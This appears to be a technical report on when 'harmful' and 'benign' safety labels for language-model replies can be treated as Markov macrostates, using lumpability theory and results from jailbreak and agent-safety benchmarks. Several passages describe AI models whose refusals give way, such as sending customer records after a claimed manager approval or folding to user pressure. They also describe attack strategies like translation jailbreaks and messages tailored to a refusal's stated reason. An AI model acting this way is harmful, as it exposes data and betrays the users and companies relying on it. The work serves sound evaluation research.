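# When harmful versus benign can be treated as a faithful macrostate of model behavior

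## What a macrostate is and how it applies to a language model

A macrostate is a set of detailed states of a system that an observer treats as one. The term comes from statistical physics, where a few quantities such as pressure and volume replace the positions and velocities of an enormous number of molecules. Safety evaluations of language models simplify in a similar way. A model's reply may run to hundreds of words, and an agent (a model that also operates software tools) may open files and send messages along the way. The evaluator usually records only "harmful" or "benign", then computes rates, trends and comparisons between models from those labels alone. Whether the labels are enough depends on what they are used for and on how the model behaves from one moment to the next.

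Suppose a company's AI assistant refuses, in two separate conversations, to send customer records to an outside address. A judge correctly labels both replies benign. In the first conversation, the user asks again and the assistant refuses again. In the second, the user adds that a manager has approved the request, and the assistant sends the records. The label omits whatever made one refusal firmer than the other, which might be the wording of an earlier turn, a file the assistant had read, or a permission stored in the company's system.

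*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models as agents on simulated business tasks that lasted 14.7 turns on average. Fragile refusals, where a model first refuses but gives in later in the same interaction, were rare in the strongest models and substantially more common in weaker ones. Unsafe actions also tended to come late. GPT-4o's runs ended in an unsafe action 5% of the time when the interaction stopped after one turn, and 22% of the time when it ran to full length.

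The simulated user in those runs adapted to each reply, so some of the difference between conversations came from the user's side. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) removed that variation by sending about 60 models the same four messages in each scene, whatever they replied, and recording whether each model held its position or folded. In one scene, a nursing student is about to drop out in the last semester to run an online shop, and in the third message asks the model to just be happy for them. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded there in both runs, and those of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 generations did so after two cautious replies. Seven of the nine did not fold in any of the other five scenes. Even with the user's words fixed within each scene, the label "held so far" did not determine what these models did next, since it came before a fold in one scene and before further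 holding in the rest. Two runs per model is a small sample, and the fold need not be called harmful, because the models took back a warning and Parikh allows that a reasonable person might do the same.

### Microstates, partitions and the Markov property

A microstate specifies the full situation in enough detail to fix the probabilities of what happens next. A partition puts every microstate into exactly one class. A macrostate is one of these classes, used as a summary.

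The days of the week make a small example. The seven days are the microstates, and "workday" and "weekend" form a partition into two macrostates. A process that moves from state to state is a Markov chain if the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one, so that knowledge of earlier states would not improve the forecast. This is the Markov property:

P(next state | present state, all earlier states) = P(next state | present state)

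The days of the week form a Markov chain, since Sunday follows Saturday whatever came before, but the labels "weekend" and "workday" do not. If today is labeled "weekend", tomorrow may be either a weekend day or a workday. Knowing yesterday's label as well would tell us which, because a weekend day after a workday is Saturday and a weekend day after a weekend day is Sunday. In a Markov chain, earlier labels would not improve the forecast once today's was known.

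### Text generation as a Markov chain

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bradley and Vigneaux (2025) describe the procedure in *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models*. The model receives a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats these steps until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length. In large models, the individual tokens don't form a Markov chain, because each token can depend on thousands or even millions of earlier tokens rather than only the one before it.

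The Markov property holds again once the state is defined as the whole text so far, because the state then contains everything the model uses to compute the next probabilities. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any model that generates text this way is equivalent to a Markov chain on token sequences up to the length of its context window, the longest text it can take in. Their smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01 the chain can move only to 010 or 011. At 011 the window is full, so the model drops the oldest token as it adds a new one, and the chain moves to 110 or 111. Two long conversations that differ only in text that has dropped out of the window are therefore in the same microstate from then on. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020,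 has about 10^9632 possible transitions. That is too many to tabulate, so any practical description has to lump states together.

An agent's microstate has to include more than text. Asif and colleagues recorded the state of the simulated environment after every turn, because an action that policy permits early in a task can become a violation once an authorisation expires. If each step in the chain is a turn of the conversation, the microstate also has to account for the user. Their simulated user based each message on the conversation so far, the type of attack and the current stage of the plan, and the transcript may not show the type or the stage. An evaluator can fix the user's messages in advance, as Parikh did, or include the user's plan in the state. Otherwise, even the complete transcript may not be a microstate of the whole conversation.

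A microstate fixes the probabilities of possible replies, and a single reply is one draw from them. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). For 32% of the prompts, the model's decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once. A benign label on one run is therefore weak evidence that the probability of harm is low, even for that exact prompt.

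### Why the labels need not form a chain of their own

The opening case becomes exact with three microstates and some invented numbers. Let a reply be a firm refusal, a fragile refusal or a harmful answer, with these probabilities for the reply after it:

| Present reply | Firm refusal next | Fragile refusal next | Harmful answer next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Fragile refusal | 0% | 40% | 60% |
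| Harmful answer | 0% | 30% | 70% |

The three kinds of reply form a Markov chain by construction, but an evaluator who sees only labels counts both kinds of refusal as "benign". If half of all conversations open with a firm refusal and half with a fragile one, the chance that a harmful answer follows the first benign reply is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60% = 31%. The chance falls to 19% after two benign replies and 10% after three, because the fragile conversations keep dropping out of the benign group while the firm ones mostly remain. A benign reply that comes straight after a harmful answer is always fragile, so the chance is 60%. The current label is "benign" in all four cases, so the label alone does not determine how likely harm is, and a rate computed from short conversations will not hold for long ones.

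The labels are guaranteed to form a Markov chain from any starting mixture if all microstates in the same class have the same probability of moving next into any given class. The firm and fragile refusals are far from meeting this condition, since their probabilities are 2% and 60%.

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the text chain to safety. It defines a set of harmful states and counts a model as safely aligned if the probability of ever reaching that set stays below a small threshold from every starting point. These definitions divide the harmless states into those from which the chain can reach a harmful state and those from which it cannot. The paper then assumes that a refusal is absorbing, meaning that the chain never leaves it, which puts every refusal in the second group. This assumption is reasonable within a single reply, since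 a model that has refused usually stops soon afterwards. It fails once the user can write again, as the overturned refusals in *BLINDSPOT* show.

### What makes a macrostate a good one

A system's states can be partitioned in many ways, some better than others. Physicists have long disagreed about whether the difference depends on the observer or on the system. Some hold that macrostates only reflect what people are able and willing to measure. Others hold that they are physical facts, since pressure drives engines whether or not anyone measures it.

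Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that each view is right about a different step. Observers choose which variables to measure, based on their interests and instruments, and that choice defines a partition of the system's states. The system's dynamics alone then determine whether the current class is enough to predict later ones. If it isn't, the observer has to add variables or take account of past observations until the Markov property holds. Shalizi and Moore reserve the word "macrostate" for the resulting classes, and they show that for any initial choice of variables there is one coarsest partition that qualifies. This report follows a looser usage, in which any class that serves as a summary is a macrostate and its quality is a separate question.

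Macroscopic variables work well as a macrostate for a gas near equilibrium. For a fixed number of molecules of an ideal gas, pressure and volume pick out the same classes of microstates as temperature and entropy. Near equilibrium, the present values of the macroscopic variables give the best possible forecast of their later values, and knowing their history or the state of the molecules would not improve it. Shalizi and Moore calculate that specifying the microstate of a cubic centimetre of argon takes about 6.6 × 10^20 bits. At fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, the internal energy is the only macroscopic variable that can still fluctuate, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits.

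They also give a simple example of a macrostate that fails and a way to fix it. An observer records only the position of a particle moving at constant velocity. The current position does not determine the next one, because the particle could be moving in either direction at any speed. Recording two successive positions, or position and velocity together, would solve the problem. A benign label on a fragile refusal is similarly incomplete, because it accurately describes the current state of the conversation but omits the variable that determines what happens next.

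A partition of microstates can predict well without being useful. Shalizi and Moore point out that an observer could put every microstate into one class and always correctly predict that the system will stay in it. Similarly, if a judge labelled every reply benign, the labels would form a perfect Markov chain. The choice of what to observe therefore matters, and the choice to observe harmful and benign comes from people's concerns about harm. The way a language model generates text doesn't guarantee that its behaviour divides along the same line.

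### Three senses in which a label can be faithful

People who call a safety label trustworthy may have any of three things in mind, and a label can have one without the others.

**Measurement** requires the label to be correct about what happened, which is the ordinary demand on a classifier or human rater. This is difficult partly because an agent's account of what it did can differ from what it did, so Asif and colleagues checked the actions agents had executed as well as the text of their replies. Results also depend on the choice of judge. In *The Instability of Safety*, the share of prompts with unstable decisions was 32% under one judge model and 27.3% under another. Both refusals in the opening case are labeled correctly, but the label still fails to separate them.

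**Dynamics.** A label meets this condition if it predicts later labels as well as the full microstate would. Some labels come close for practical purposes. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a Markov chain to changes in models' answers to mathematics questions over repeated prompting. The chain's simulated accuracy at the tenth turn was off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is good evidence that the chain can forecast average accuracy, but weaker evidence for the Markov property, because errors about individual conversations can cancel out in an average. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) likewise fits a two-state chain to labels for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, but one can fit such a chain whether or not the Markov property holds. A predictable label can also be incorrect. If a judge mistook every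 French reply for a harmful one, its labels would be easy to forecast because conversations tend to stay in one language.

For a macrostate to be faithful under intervention, changing its label must have one definite effect. Suppose harmful replies cluster because some users are determined to obtain them. A harmful label now then predicts well that the next label will be harmful. But if an evaluator replaces the harmful reply with a refusal and lets the conversation continue, the determined user is still there, and the later labels may hardly change.

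*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) formally defines one property for prediction and one for intervention. A coarse description is informationally closed if knowing the microstates would not improve predictions of its future. It is causally closed if every distinction that matters to that future is available at the coarse level. The review *Emergence* (2025) describes these properties as prediction and control without lower-level information. Rosas and colleagues prove the two equivalent, but the result gives guarantees about interventions only if the observer sees the whole system, so that the probabilities found by observation still hold when someone intervenes. Transcripts seldom meet that condition because they don't contain the user's intentions, so intervention usually still needs a separate test.

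Another difficulty is that an evaluator can change a reply's label only by changing its text, and many different texts would turn a harmful reply into a benign one. In the invented chain above, the evaluator could substitute a firm refusal or a fragile one. Both would be recorded as the same intervention, from harmful to benign, but the chance of harm in the next reply would be 2% after the firm refusal and 60% after the fragile one.

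## Choosing what to label and what the label must predict

An evaluator who uses "harmful" and "benign" as macrostates has to choose what to label, where to draw the line between the classes, how often to label, and what claim the labels will support. The claim matters most, because some claims require only accurate labels, while others also require each label to predict the next.

### The unit

The label can apply to a single reply, a turn (a user's message and the reply to it), one step of an agent, or a whole conversation. A conversation can be harmful even if every step looks benign. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company.

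Attack success rates are often measured per request, and a request counts as a success if any of several replies to it is harmful. If each reply independently has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 1% chance per reply becomes about 60% over 90 replies.

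They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, without any jailbreak. In their main benchmark, a language-model judge labeled none of the replies to these requests harmful. When they sampled 100 replies to each request, the same judge labeled at least one reply harmful for half of the requests. If every request carried the same risk, a chance of about 0.7% that any given reply is labeled harmful would produce this result. Some of these labels may be wrong, since some replies were incoherent and taking the highest-scoring of 100 replies also picks out the judge's mistakes.

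### Where the line runs between harmful and benign

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides 510 harmful behaviours, written rules for labelling replies, and a classifier that applies the rules to most of the behaviours. The classifier takes a description of the behaviour and a model's reply, and outputs yes or no.

Under the rules, a reply that carries out the behaviour counts as harmful even if it includes caveats or warnings. Vague or very short instances do not count, and neither does a reply that only discusses or analyses the behaviour. A clear attempt counts even if it fails, so malware with a bug still counts as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues included failed attempts to separate a model's safety from its skill. If the behaviour involves writing code, the reply must contain code as well as instructions. A reply that is harmful in a different way from the one requested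 does not count. The reply must be in English or otherwise easy for an English speaker to recognise as a success.

A "benign" label under these rules therefore means that the reply was not a clear instance of the requested behaviour. The class includes firm refusals, vague half-answers, commentary and harmful text on another subject. A model that has just given a vague half-answer may be much closer to full compliance than one that has refused, but both replies get the same label. This is reasonable for scoring single replies, as the rules are meant to do, but it gives no reason to expect the two classes to predict the next turn.

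The rules date from 2024, but researchers still use them. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the official classifier, and *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compute attack success rates. On its own validation set, the classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for a method that mainly detects refusals. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested it on 400 replies from another human-labelled dataset and found 88.3% agreement. JADES, the best of the six evaluators compared, reached 92.3%.

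These evaluators also differ in what they count as a success. JailbreakRadar accepts incomplete or fictionalised help, whereas JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. StrongREJECT gives refusals a score of zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are.

Such differences can change a result almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a judge followed StrongREJECT's instructions to assess whether the same replies gave harmful help. For one of the three models, they read the 50 replies that a scoring model had rated most harmful and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

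For agents, the classes usually have to describe the environment as well as the text. *ProbGuard* (2025), a system that monitors agents as they run, defines its classes by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. In its example, the agent went from being in the kitchen with the stove off to having the stove on in 31 of 184 observed transitions (17%). With k facts there are up to 2^k classes, so each added fact can double the number of transition rows to estimate.

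### The time step and classes that are never left

A time step can be a token, a turn or an agent's action, and the choice affects which assumptions are reasonable. For example, Kao and colleagues assume that refusals are absorbing, which is reasonable for the tokens of a single reply but not for the turns of a conversation.

Kao and colleagues ask how deep into a reply safety training should reach. Earlier work had traced many jailbreaks to training that affects only the first few tokens. They use "safety depth" for the position at which the model refuses. They model fine-tuning as a series of updates to the chain's transition probabilities. Each update makes the chain more likely to stay in a refusal, and they prove that enough updates make the refusal nearly absorbing. In their example, the probability of staying starts at 70% and rises to 77% after one update and 84% after two. The sixth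 update would take it past 100%, so in their experiments they normalise the probabilities.

The theorem depends on the assumption that every update pushes toward refusal in this way. Kao and colleagues also trained small models on differently arranged refusal data. Gemma 2B's average safety score was 0.35 without this training and 0.61 with the arrangement they recommend. This is some evidence that the method reduces harmful replies, though the judge was a very small model. The experiment does not test whether refusals are absorbing, because the scores do not measure how often a model leaves a refusal.

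In a chain of this kind, the chance of ever reaching harm from a starting distribution p₀ is

p₀ᵀ (I − Q)⁻¹ Q_harm **1**

Here Q contains the probabilities of moving among the harmless states that can still lead to harm, Q_harm contains the probabilities of moving from them into harm, and **1** is a column of ones that sums the probabilities in each row of Q_harm. The inverse matrix gives the expected number of visits to each of these harmless states before the chain leaves them for good.

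Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step is a reply, and that an ordinary reply leads to another ordinary reply 95% of the time, to a refusal 4% of the time and to a harmful reply 1% of the time. If refusals are absorbing, Q is the single number 0.95. The chain makes 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 ordinary replies on average, each with a 1% chance of leading to harm, so the chance of ever reaching harm is 20%. Now let the model go back from a refusal to an ordinary reply just 1% of the time:

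| Further replies | Chance of harm if refusals are absorbing | Chance of harm if 1% of refusals give way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 20% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 85% |
| No limit | 20% | 100% |

Tests of ten replies could hardly distinguish the two chains. The long-run figures differ because of an assumption about refusals that the evaluator made before seeing any data.

Other researchers make harm absorbing. Dhodapkar and Pishori do so because nobody can unsend an email, and their model then makes an eventual violation certain for every agent. An absorbing violation is harmless as a definition, since "a leak has occurred by now" stays true once it is true. The prediction that a leak will eventually occur needs more support. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which studies agents that learn without having their environment reset, writes the probability of still being safe after t steps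 as a product:

P(safe after t steps) = (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) … (1 − εₜ₋₁)

where each ε is the probability of entering an irreversible state at that step. The paper concludes that permanent failure is inevitable unless the agent can avoid the hazard completely. This is true if ε stays above some fixed positive level, but not in general. If the risk is 5% at the first step and halves at every later step, the agent has about a 90% chance of staying safe forever. A forecast for a stated number of steps is easier to defend than a long-run result. Regular resets also limit the risk in each run, although a new conversation doesn't bring back a leaked file.

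*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) makes both success and failure absorbing states in its model of agent runs, so that the data determine how runs divide between the two. But the split also depends on the estimation method, which adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition to avoid probabilities of zero. If there are five kinds of intermediate step, and one of them occurs 93 times without ever leading directly to failure, the model still gives it a 1 / (93 + 5 + 2) = 1% chance of moving directly to failure. Failure is therefore reachable from every intermediate state of the fitted chain, even if it was never observed to follow that state.

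### Four claims and what each one needs

**A rate on a fixed set of single-turn prompts** needs correct labels and a defined sample. HarmBench's rate is the fraction of test prompts whose replies count as harmful. Each prompt starts a fresh context and the test ends after the reply, so the rate is the same whether a benign reply was a firm refusal or a fragile one.

The definition of the sample has to cover how the model generates its replies. Mazeika and colleagues found that the token limit on replies could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when replies were scored by matching phrases, so they fixed the limit at 512. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate always depends on the model together with how the evaluator tries to elicit harm, the threat model, the scoring rule and the sampling procedure.

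A test that finds no harm can miss a low harm rate if the sample is small. Kaur calculates that if the true harm rate is 1%, an evaluator needs 299 independent prompts to have more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. By the same formula, a true rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000. The result also applies to ordinary use only if the test prompts resemble what users send.

**A forecast over later turns** needs the labels to have the Markov property, at least approximately. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) uses a related condition, the informational closure introduced earlier, which lets the forecaster use all past labels. "Weekend" and "workday" meet this condition without forming a Markov chain, because a forecaster can work out the exact day from a long enough record of the labels. An evaluator whose labels lack the Markov property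 may therefore still be able to forecast from several past labels together.

The placement of class boundaries can matter more than the number of classes. Rosas simulated networks that stored three letters as patterns, in every rotation and reflection. Classes that followed the symmetries of the patterns predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings into the same number of classes. The boundary between harmful and benign has no comparable tie to the dynamics of a language model.

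**A comparison between models** must measure the same quantity equally well for each model, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues. There were no harmful replies in one of the Llama 2 results above, and half of all requests succeeded in the other. If these results came from two different models, they would look like a large difference in safety.

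**A claim about what an intervention would do** needs causal abstraction, in which an intervention on the labels has the same result as any matching intervention on the microstates. Every way of turning a harmful reply into a benign one must then have the same effect on later labels, at least approximately. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* moves from forecasting to a claim of this kind when it proposes to estimate the effect of a design change, such as giving an agent a fallback tool, by altering some of the fitted chain's transition probabilities without running the agent again. The calculation holds each state's chance of immediate success fixed. If the new tool also led the agent to plan differently, those chances could change too, and a good fit to the old runs would not reveal it, so the direct test is to run the agent with the tool.

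### Why a label can pass every dynamical test and still be useless

The previous section mentioned that a judge who labels every reply benign produces a perfect Markov chain. Amjad, Blöchl and Geiger (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation*, show that this is a general problem for methods that search for good partitions. One measure of how far a partition is from being lumpable is

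H(next label | present label) − H(next label | present microstate)

where H is the average uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The difference is the predictive information lost by keeping only the label. If it is zero, the labels form a Markov chain. A judge who always answers "benign" scores zero, but so does one who tosses a coin without reading the reply, because even the full transcript would not help anyone predict the next toss. A search that minimises this measure alone can therefore end at a partition that carries no information.

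Amjad and colleagues add a second measure, the amount of information that the present label carries about the next one. It is zero for both of these judges. This measure isn't enough alone either, because labels that rarely change can score well on it even if the microstate would predict the next label better. Amjad and colleagues therefore use a cost function that weighs the two measures against each other.

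Rare harm creates a milder version of the same problem. Suppose that one benign reply in a hundred is fragile, with a 10% chance that the next reply is harmful, and that the others carry no risk. The next reply is then harmful one time in a thousand, so its label has only 0.0114 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the microstate would remove 0.0067 of those bits, but knowing that the present reply is benign removes none. The present reply's label keeps none of the available predictive information, yet a loss of 0.0067 bits looks negligible next to the one bit of a coin toss. For a model that seldom does harm, an evaluator should therefore report the share of the available information that the label keeps.

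## The exact condition for a label to have its own dynamics

Equal probabilities within each class are enough for the labels to form a Markov chain from any starting mixture. Kemeny and Snell (1976) proved in *Finite Markov Chains* that they are also necessary.

### Kemeny and Snell's theorem

We write p(x → B) for the probability that a chain in microstate x will be in class B at the next step. A chain is lumpable with respect to a partition if, for every starting distribution over microstates, the labels form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities. Kemeny and Snell proved that a chain is lumpable if and only if, for every pair of classes A and B, p(x → B) is the same for every x in A.

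With two classes, it is enough to check that microstates in the same class have the same chance of a harmful next reply. Their chances of a benign reply are then also equal, because every reply is either benign or harmful. Microstates in the same class can differ in any other way.

The condition is necessary. If the chain starts in a microstate x of class A, the first label is A, and the next label is B with probability p(x → B). If it starts in another microstate y of the same class, that probability is p(y → B). These two probabilities must be equal if the labels have the same transition probabilities however the chain starts.

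To see that it is sufficient, suppose that every microstate in A moves into B with the same probability, p(A → B). Take any starting distribution and any sequence of labels that ends in A. Someone who has seen only the labels doesn't know the exact microstate, but can work out a probability w(x) for each x in A, and these weights sum to one. The microstates form a Markov chain, so given x the earlier labels add nothing. Hence

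P(next label is B | all labels so far) = Σ w(x) p(x → B) = p(A → B) Σ w(x) = p(A → B)

where the sums run over the microstates in A. Earlier labels can change only the weights, and the weights have dropped out.

If there is an opening state that no conversation returns to, the labels could form a Markov chain from every start but have transition probabilities that depend on the start. The definition rules out such cases by requiring the same transition probabilities from every start.

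### Firm refusals, wavering refusals and harm

Suppose a model's replies are of three kinds and follow one another with these invented probabilities:

| Present reply | Firm refusal next | Wavering refusal next | Harmful reply next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal (R) | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Wavering refusal (W) | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Harmful reply (H) | 30% | 20% | 50% |

A judge labels both R and W benign. The condition fails at once, since the chance of harm next is 2% from R and 30% from W. Over two turns, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

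from R: 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 6.2%

from W: 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 42.6%

Kemeny and Snell show that if a lumpable chain has absorbing states, the average time to absorption is the same from every microstate in a class. If harm is absorbing here, the first harmful reply comes after 18.9 turns on average from a firm refusal and 11.1 from a wavering one. The ratio of these times is much smaller than 30 to 2 because the model often returns from wavering to firm refusals and sometimes moves from firm refusals to wavering.

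Now let both kinds of refusal lead to harm 5% of the time. A firm refusal still leads to another firm one 90% of the time, and a wavering refusal to another wavering one 40% of the time, so the new rows are 90%, 5%, 5% for R and 55%, 40%, 5% for W. The row for H can stay as it was. The condition holds, and the three-state chain reduces to this one:

| Present label | Benign next | Harmful next |
|---|---|---|
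| Benign | 95% | 5% |
| Harmful | 50% | 50% |

The carry-over is λ = 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The chance of harm within two turns is now 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% from either kind of refusal, and the average wait for harm is 20 turns. The small matrix also forecasts harm correctly any number of turns ahead. Firm refusals still tend to lead to more firm refusals, and wavering ones often lead to more wavering, but this difference no longer affects the chance of harm.

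The original chain can also be partitioned into labels with their own dynamics. Wavering refusals and harmful replies both lead to a firm refusal 30% of the time, so the labels "firm" and "not firm" form a Markov chain. They predict the next firm refusal as well as the full microstate would. A safety evaluator wouldn't choose these labels, though, because they don't give the chance of harm when "not firm" includes both harmful replies and wavering refusals.

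Finding such partitions by trial is impractical for all but tiny chains. Even the 14-state language model that Zekri and colleagues used as their smallest example has 190,899,322 possible partitions. *A Dual Eigenvector Condition for Strong Lumpability of Markov Chains* (Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup, 2007) gives a quicker method. For two classes, it requires finding a score for each microstate, equal within each class and different between them, such that the expected score after one step is a fixed multiple of the present score. In the altered chain, a score of 1 for both refusals and −10 for a harmful reply works. After a refusal the expected score is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, and after a harmful reply it is 0.50 × 1 − 0.50 × 10 = −4.5. The multiple is 0.45 in both cases, the same as the carry-over. The method needs the full transition matrix, so it can be used on small models of a conversation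 but not on the conversation itself.

### Weak lumpability and the mix inside a class

Kemeny and Snell's condition covers every starting distribution, but a benchmark has only one. The labels might form a Markov chain from that one and not from others. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) defines a chain as strongly lumpable if the labels are Markov for all starting distributions, and weakly lumpable if they are Markov for at least one.

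*Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a deck of four cards, which from top to bottom are a queen, a jack, an ace and a king. Each shuffle either leaves the deck alone or applies one of three rearrangements, all of which send the top card to the bottom and none of which brings the second card to the top. A card counter sees only the top card after each shuffle. If the queen is on top after each of the first two shuffles, the deck hasn't moved, so the jack is still second and can't come next. Someone who had seen only the latest queen couldn't rule the jack out, so remembering earlier top cards helps predict the next one. With the same shuffles but a random starting order, where a coin toss decides whether to swap the two middle cards before the first shuffle, the earlier top cards add nothing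 to the prediction and the top cards form a Markov chain.

A benchmark can have the same property. Keep the row for firm refusals from the first table and change the other two:

| Present reply | Firm refusal next | Wavering refusal next | Harmful reply next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Wavering refusal | 3% | 67% | 30% |
| Harmful reply | 30% | 10% | 60% |

Suppose all first replies in the benchmark are refusals, three quarters of them firm and the rest wavering. The chance that the next reply is harmful is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%. Of the second replies, 68.25% are firm refusals and 22.75% are wavering ones, which is again a ratio of three to one. Benign replies that follow a harmful one also split three to one. So the chance of harm after a benign reply is 9%, whatever labels came before it.

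Suppose users are more persuasive in deployment, so that only a quarter of first replies are firm. The model, the judge and the first label are unchanged.

| Benign replies so far | Chance of harm next, benchmark mix | Chance of harm next, deployment mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 23% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 9% | 19% |

The evaluator could not have detected this error by testing the benchmark's labels, however many transcripts they collected, because those labels do form a Markov chain. They would have had to look inside the benign class or deliberately change the mix. The error shrinks as a conversation goes on, and in this chain it disappears after the first harmful reply. It still matters if conversations are short and each new one starts from the deployment mix.

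*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2018) divides the information that a label loses into a part that earlier labels can supply and a part that they can't. In the benchmark above, the next label after a benign reply has 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether that reply was a firm or a wavering refusal would remove 0.11 bits, but knowing all the earlier labels would remove none. A test for memory in the labels therefore gives only a lower bound on the information they lose.

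Many chains are not weakly lumpable. If a chain can get from any microstate to any other, it is weakly lumpable only if the labels are Markov when the chain starts from its long-run mix of microstates. Crane and colleagues give a short proof of this older result. The chain in the first table of this section does not meet this condition. In the long run, harm follows 6.3% of all benign replies but 13.2% of those that come straight after a harmful reply, so no choice of benchmark cases would make the labels a Markov chain.

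When a chain consists of parts that never lead into one another, the transition probabilities of the labels can depend on how the chain starts. *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates* (2018) points out this dependence for weak lumpability in general. Crane and colleagues describe a pentagon with numbered corners that at each step either stays put or turns by one corner. The number at the top counts down if the front faces the viewer and up if the back does. Either way, the numbers form a Markov chain. If the viewer doesn't know which face is showing, the first change of number reveals it, and from then on remembering the direction helps predict the next number. Similarly, one benchmark might contain only conversations with a 2% chance of harm at every turn, and another only conversations with a 30% chance. The labels from either benchmark alone would form a Markov chain,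 but pooling the two would produce labels with memory.

### Adding the user

So far each microstate has had a single row of probabilities, which takes the user's behaviour as given. In a real conversation the user chooses what to write, and the probability p(x, u → B) of moving from microstate x into B depends on the message u. The condition is then that, for each allowed message u, all microstates in A must have the same probability of moving into B.

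Computer scientists call this condition probabilistic bisimulation, which K. G. Larsen and A. Skou described in 1991 for systems that respond to outside actions. It groups states so that, for every action, any two states in a group have the same probability of moving into each group. If only one action is possible, this is lumpability. When the actions are messages, the condition guarantees that the chance of harm depends only on the latest label and the next message, so a user who studies the full transcript can do no better than one who sees only the labels.

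Averaging over messages is not enough. Suppose a model refuses in two ways, sometimes because the rules forbid a request and sometimes because nobody has approved it, and a user has two replies available:

| User's next message | Chance of harm after "the rules forbid it" | Chance of harm after "nobody has approved it" |
|---|---|---|
| Says the rules have changed | 9% | 1% |
| Says a manager has approved | 1% | 9% |

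A simulated user who picks between these messages at random gets a harmful reply 5% of the time after either refusal, so the benign label passes the test, and the forecast chance of harm over ten turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. But the refusals differ in which message is more likely to get a harmful reply, and picking at random averages out that difference. A user who reads the refusal and answers the reason it gives succeeds 9% of the time at every turn, which gives a 61% chance of harm over ten turns.

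The condition covers every allowed message, so it fails if one message separates two microstates with the same label, even if a million others work equally well from both. An adversary needs only one such message. Evaluators can also refute the condition by finding one, but they can't establish it by trying many messages. They can narrow the claim, for example to an application in which users choose from a fixed menu of requests.

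Lumpability does not imply safety. A jailbreak that succeeds 90% of the time from every benign context is compatible with the condition because its success rate is the same in all of them, and the label would then predict the harm very well.

### Symmetry and the Land of Oz

Exact lumpability does occur in theory, and the reason is often symmetry. Kemeny and Snell use the weather in the Land of Oz, where there are never two nice days in a row:

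| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Rain and snow both lead to a nice day with probability 1/4, so they can be lumped together as bad weather. A nice day always leads to bad weather, and bad weather leads to more bad weather with probability 3/4. Lumping nice days with snow instead doesn't work, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but follows snow with probability 1/4.

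Atay and colleagues explain why the first grouping works. Swapping rain and snow throughout the table leaves every probability the same. In general, if a set of rearrangements leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, we can lump together the states that they map to one another. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) uses the same idea to simplify models in which arriving items wait for compatible partners. It finds the groupings from the symmetries of the graph that specifies which items are compatible.

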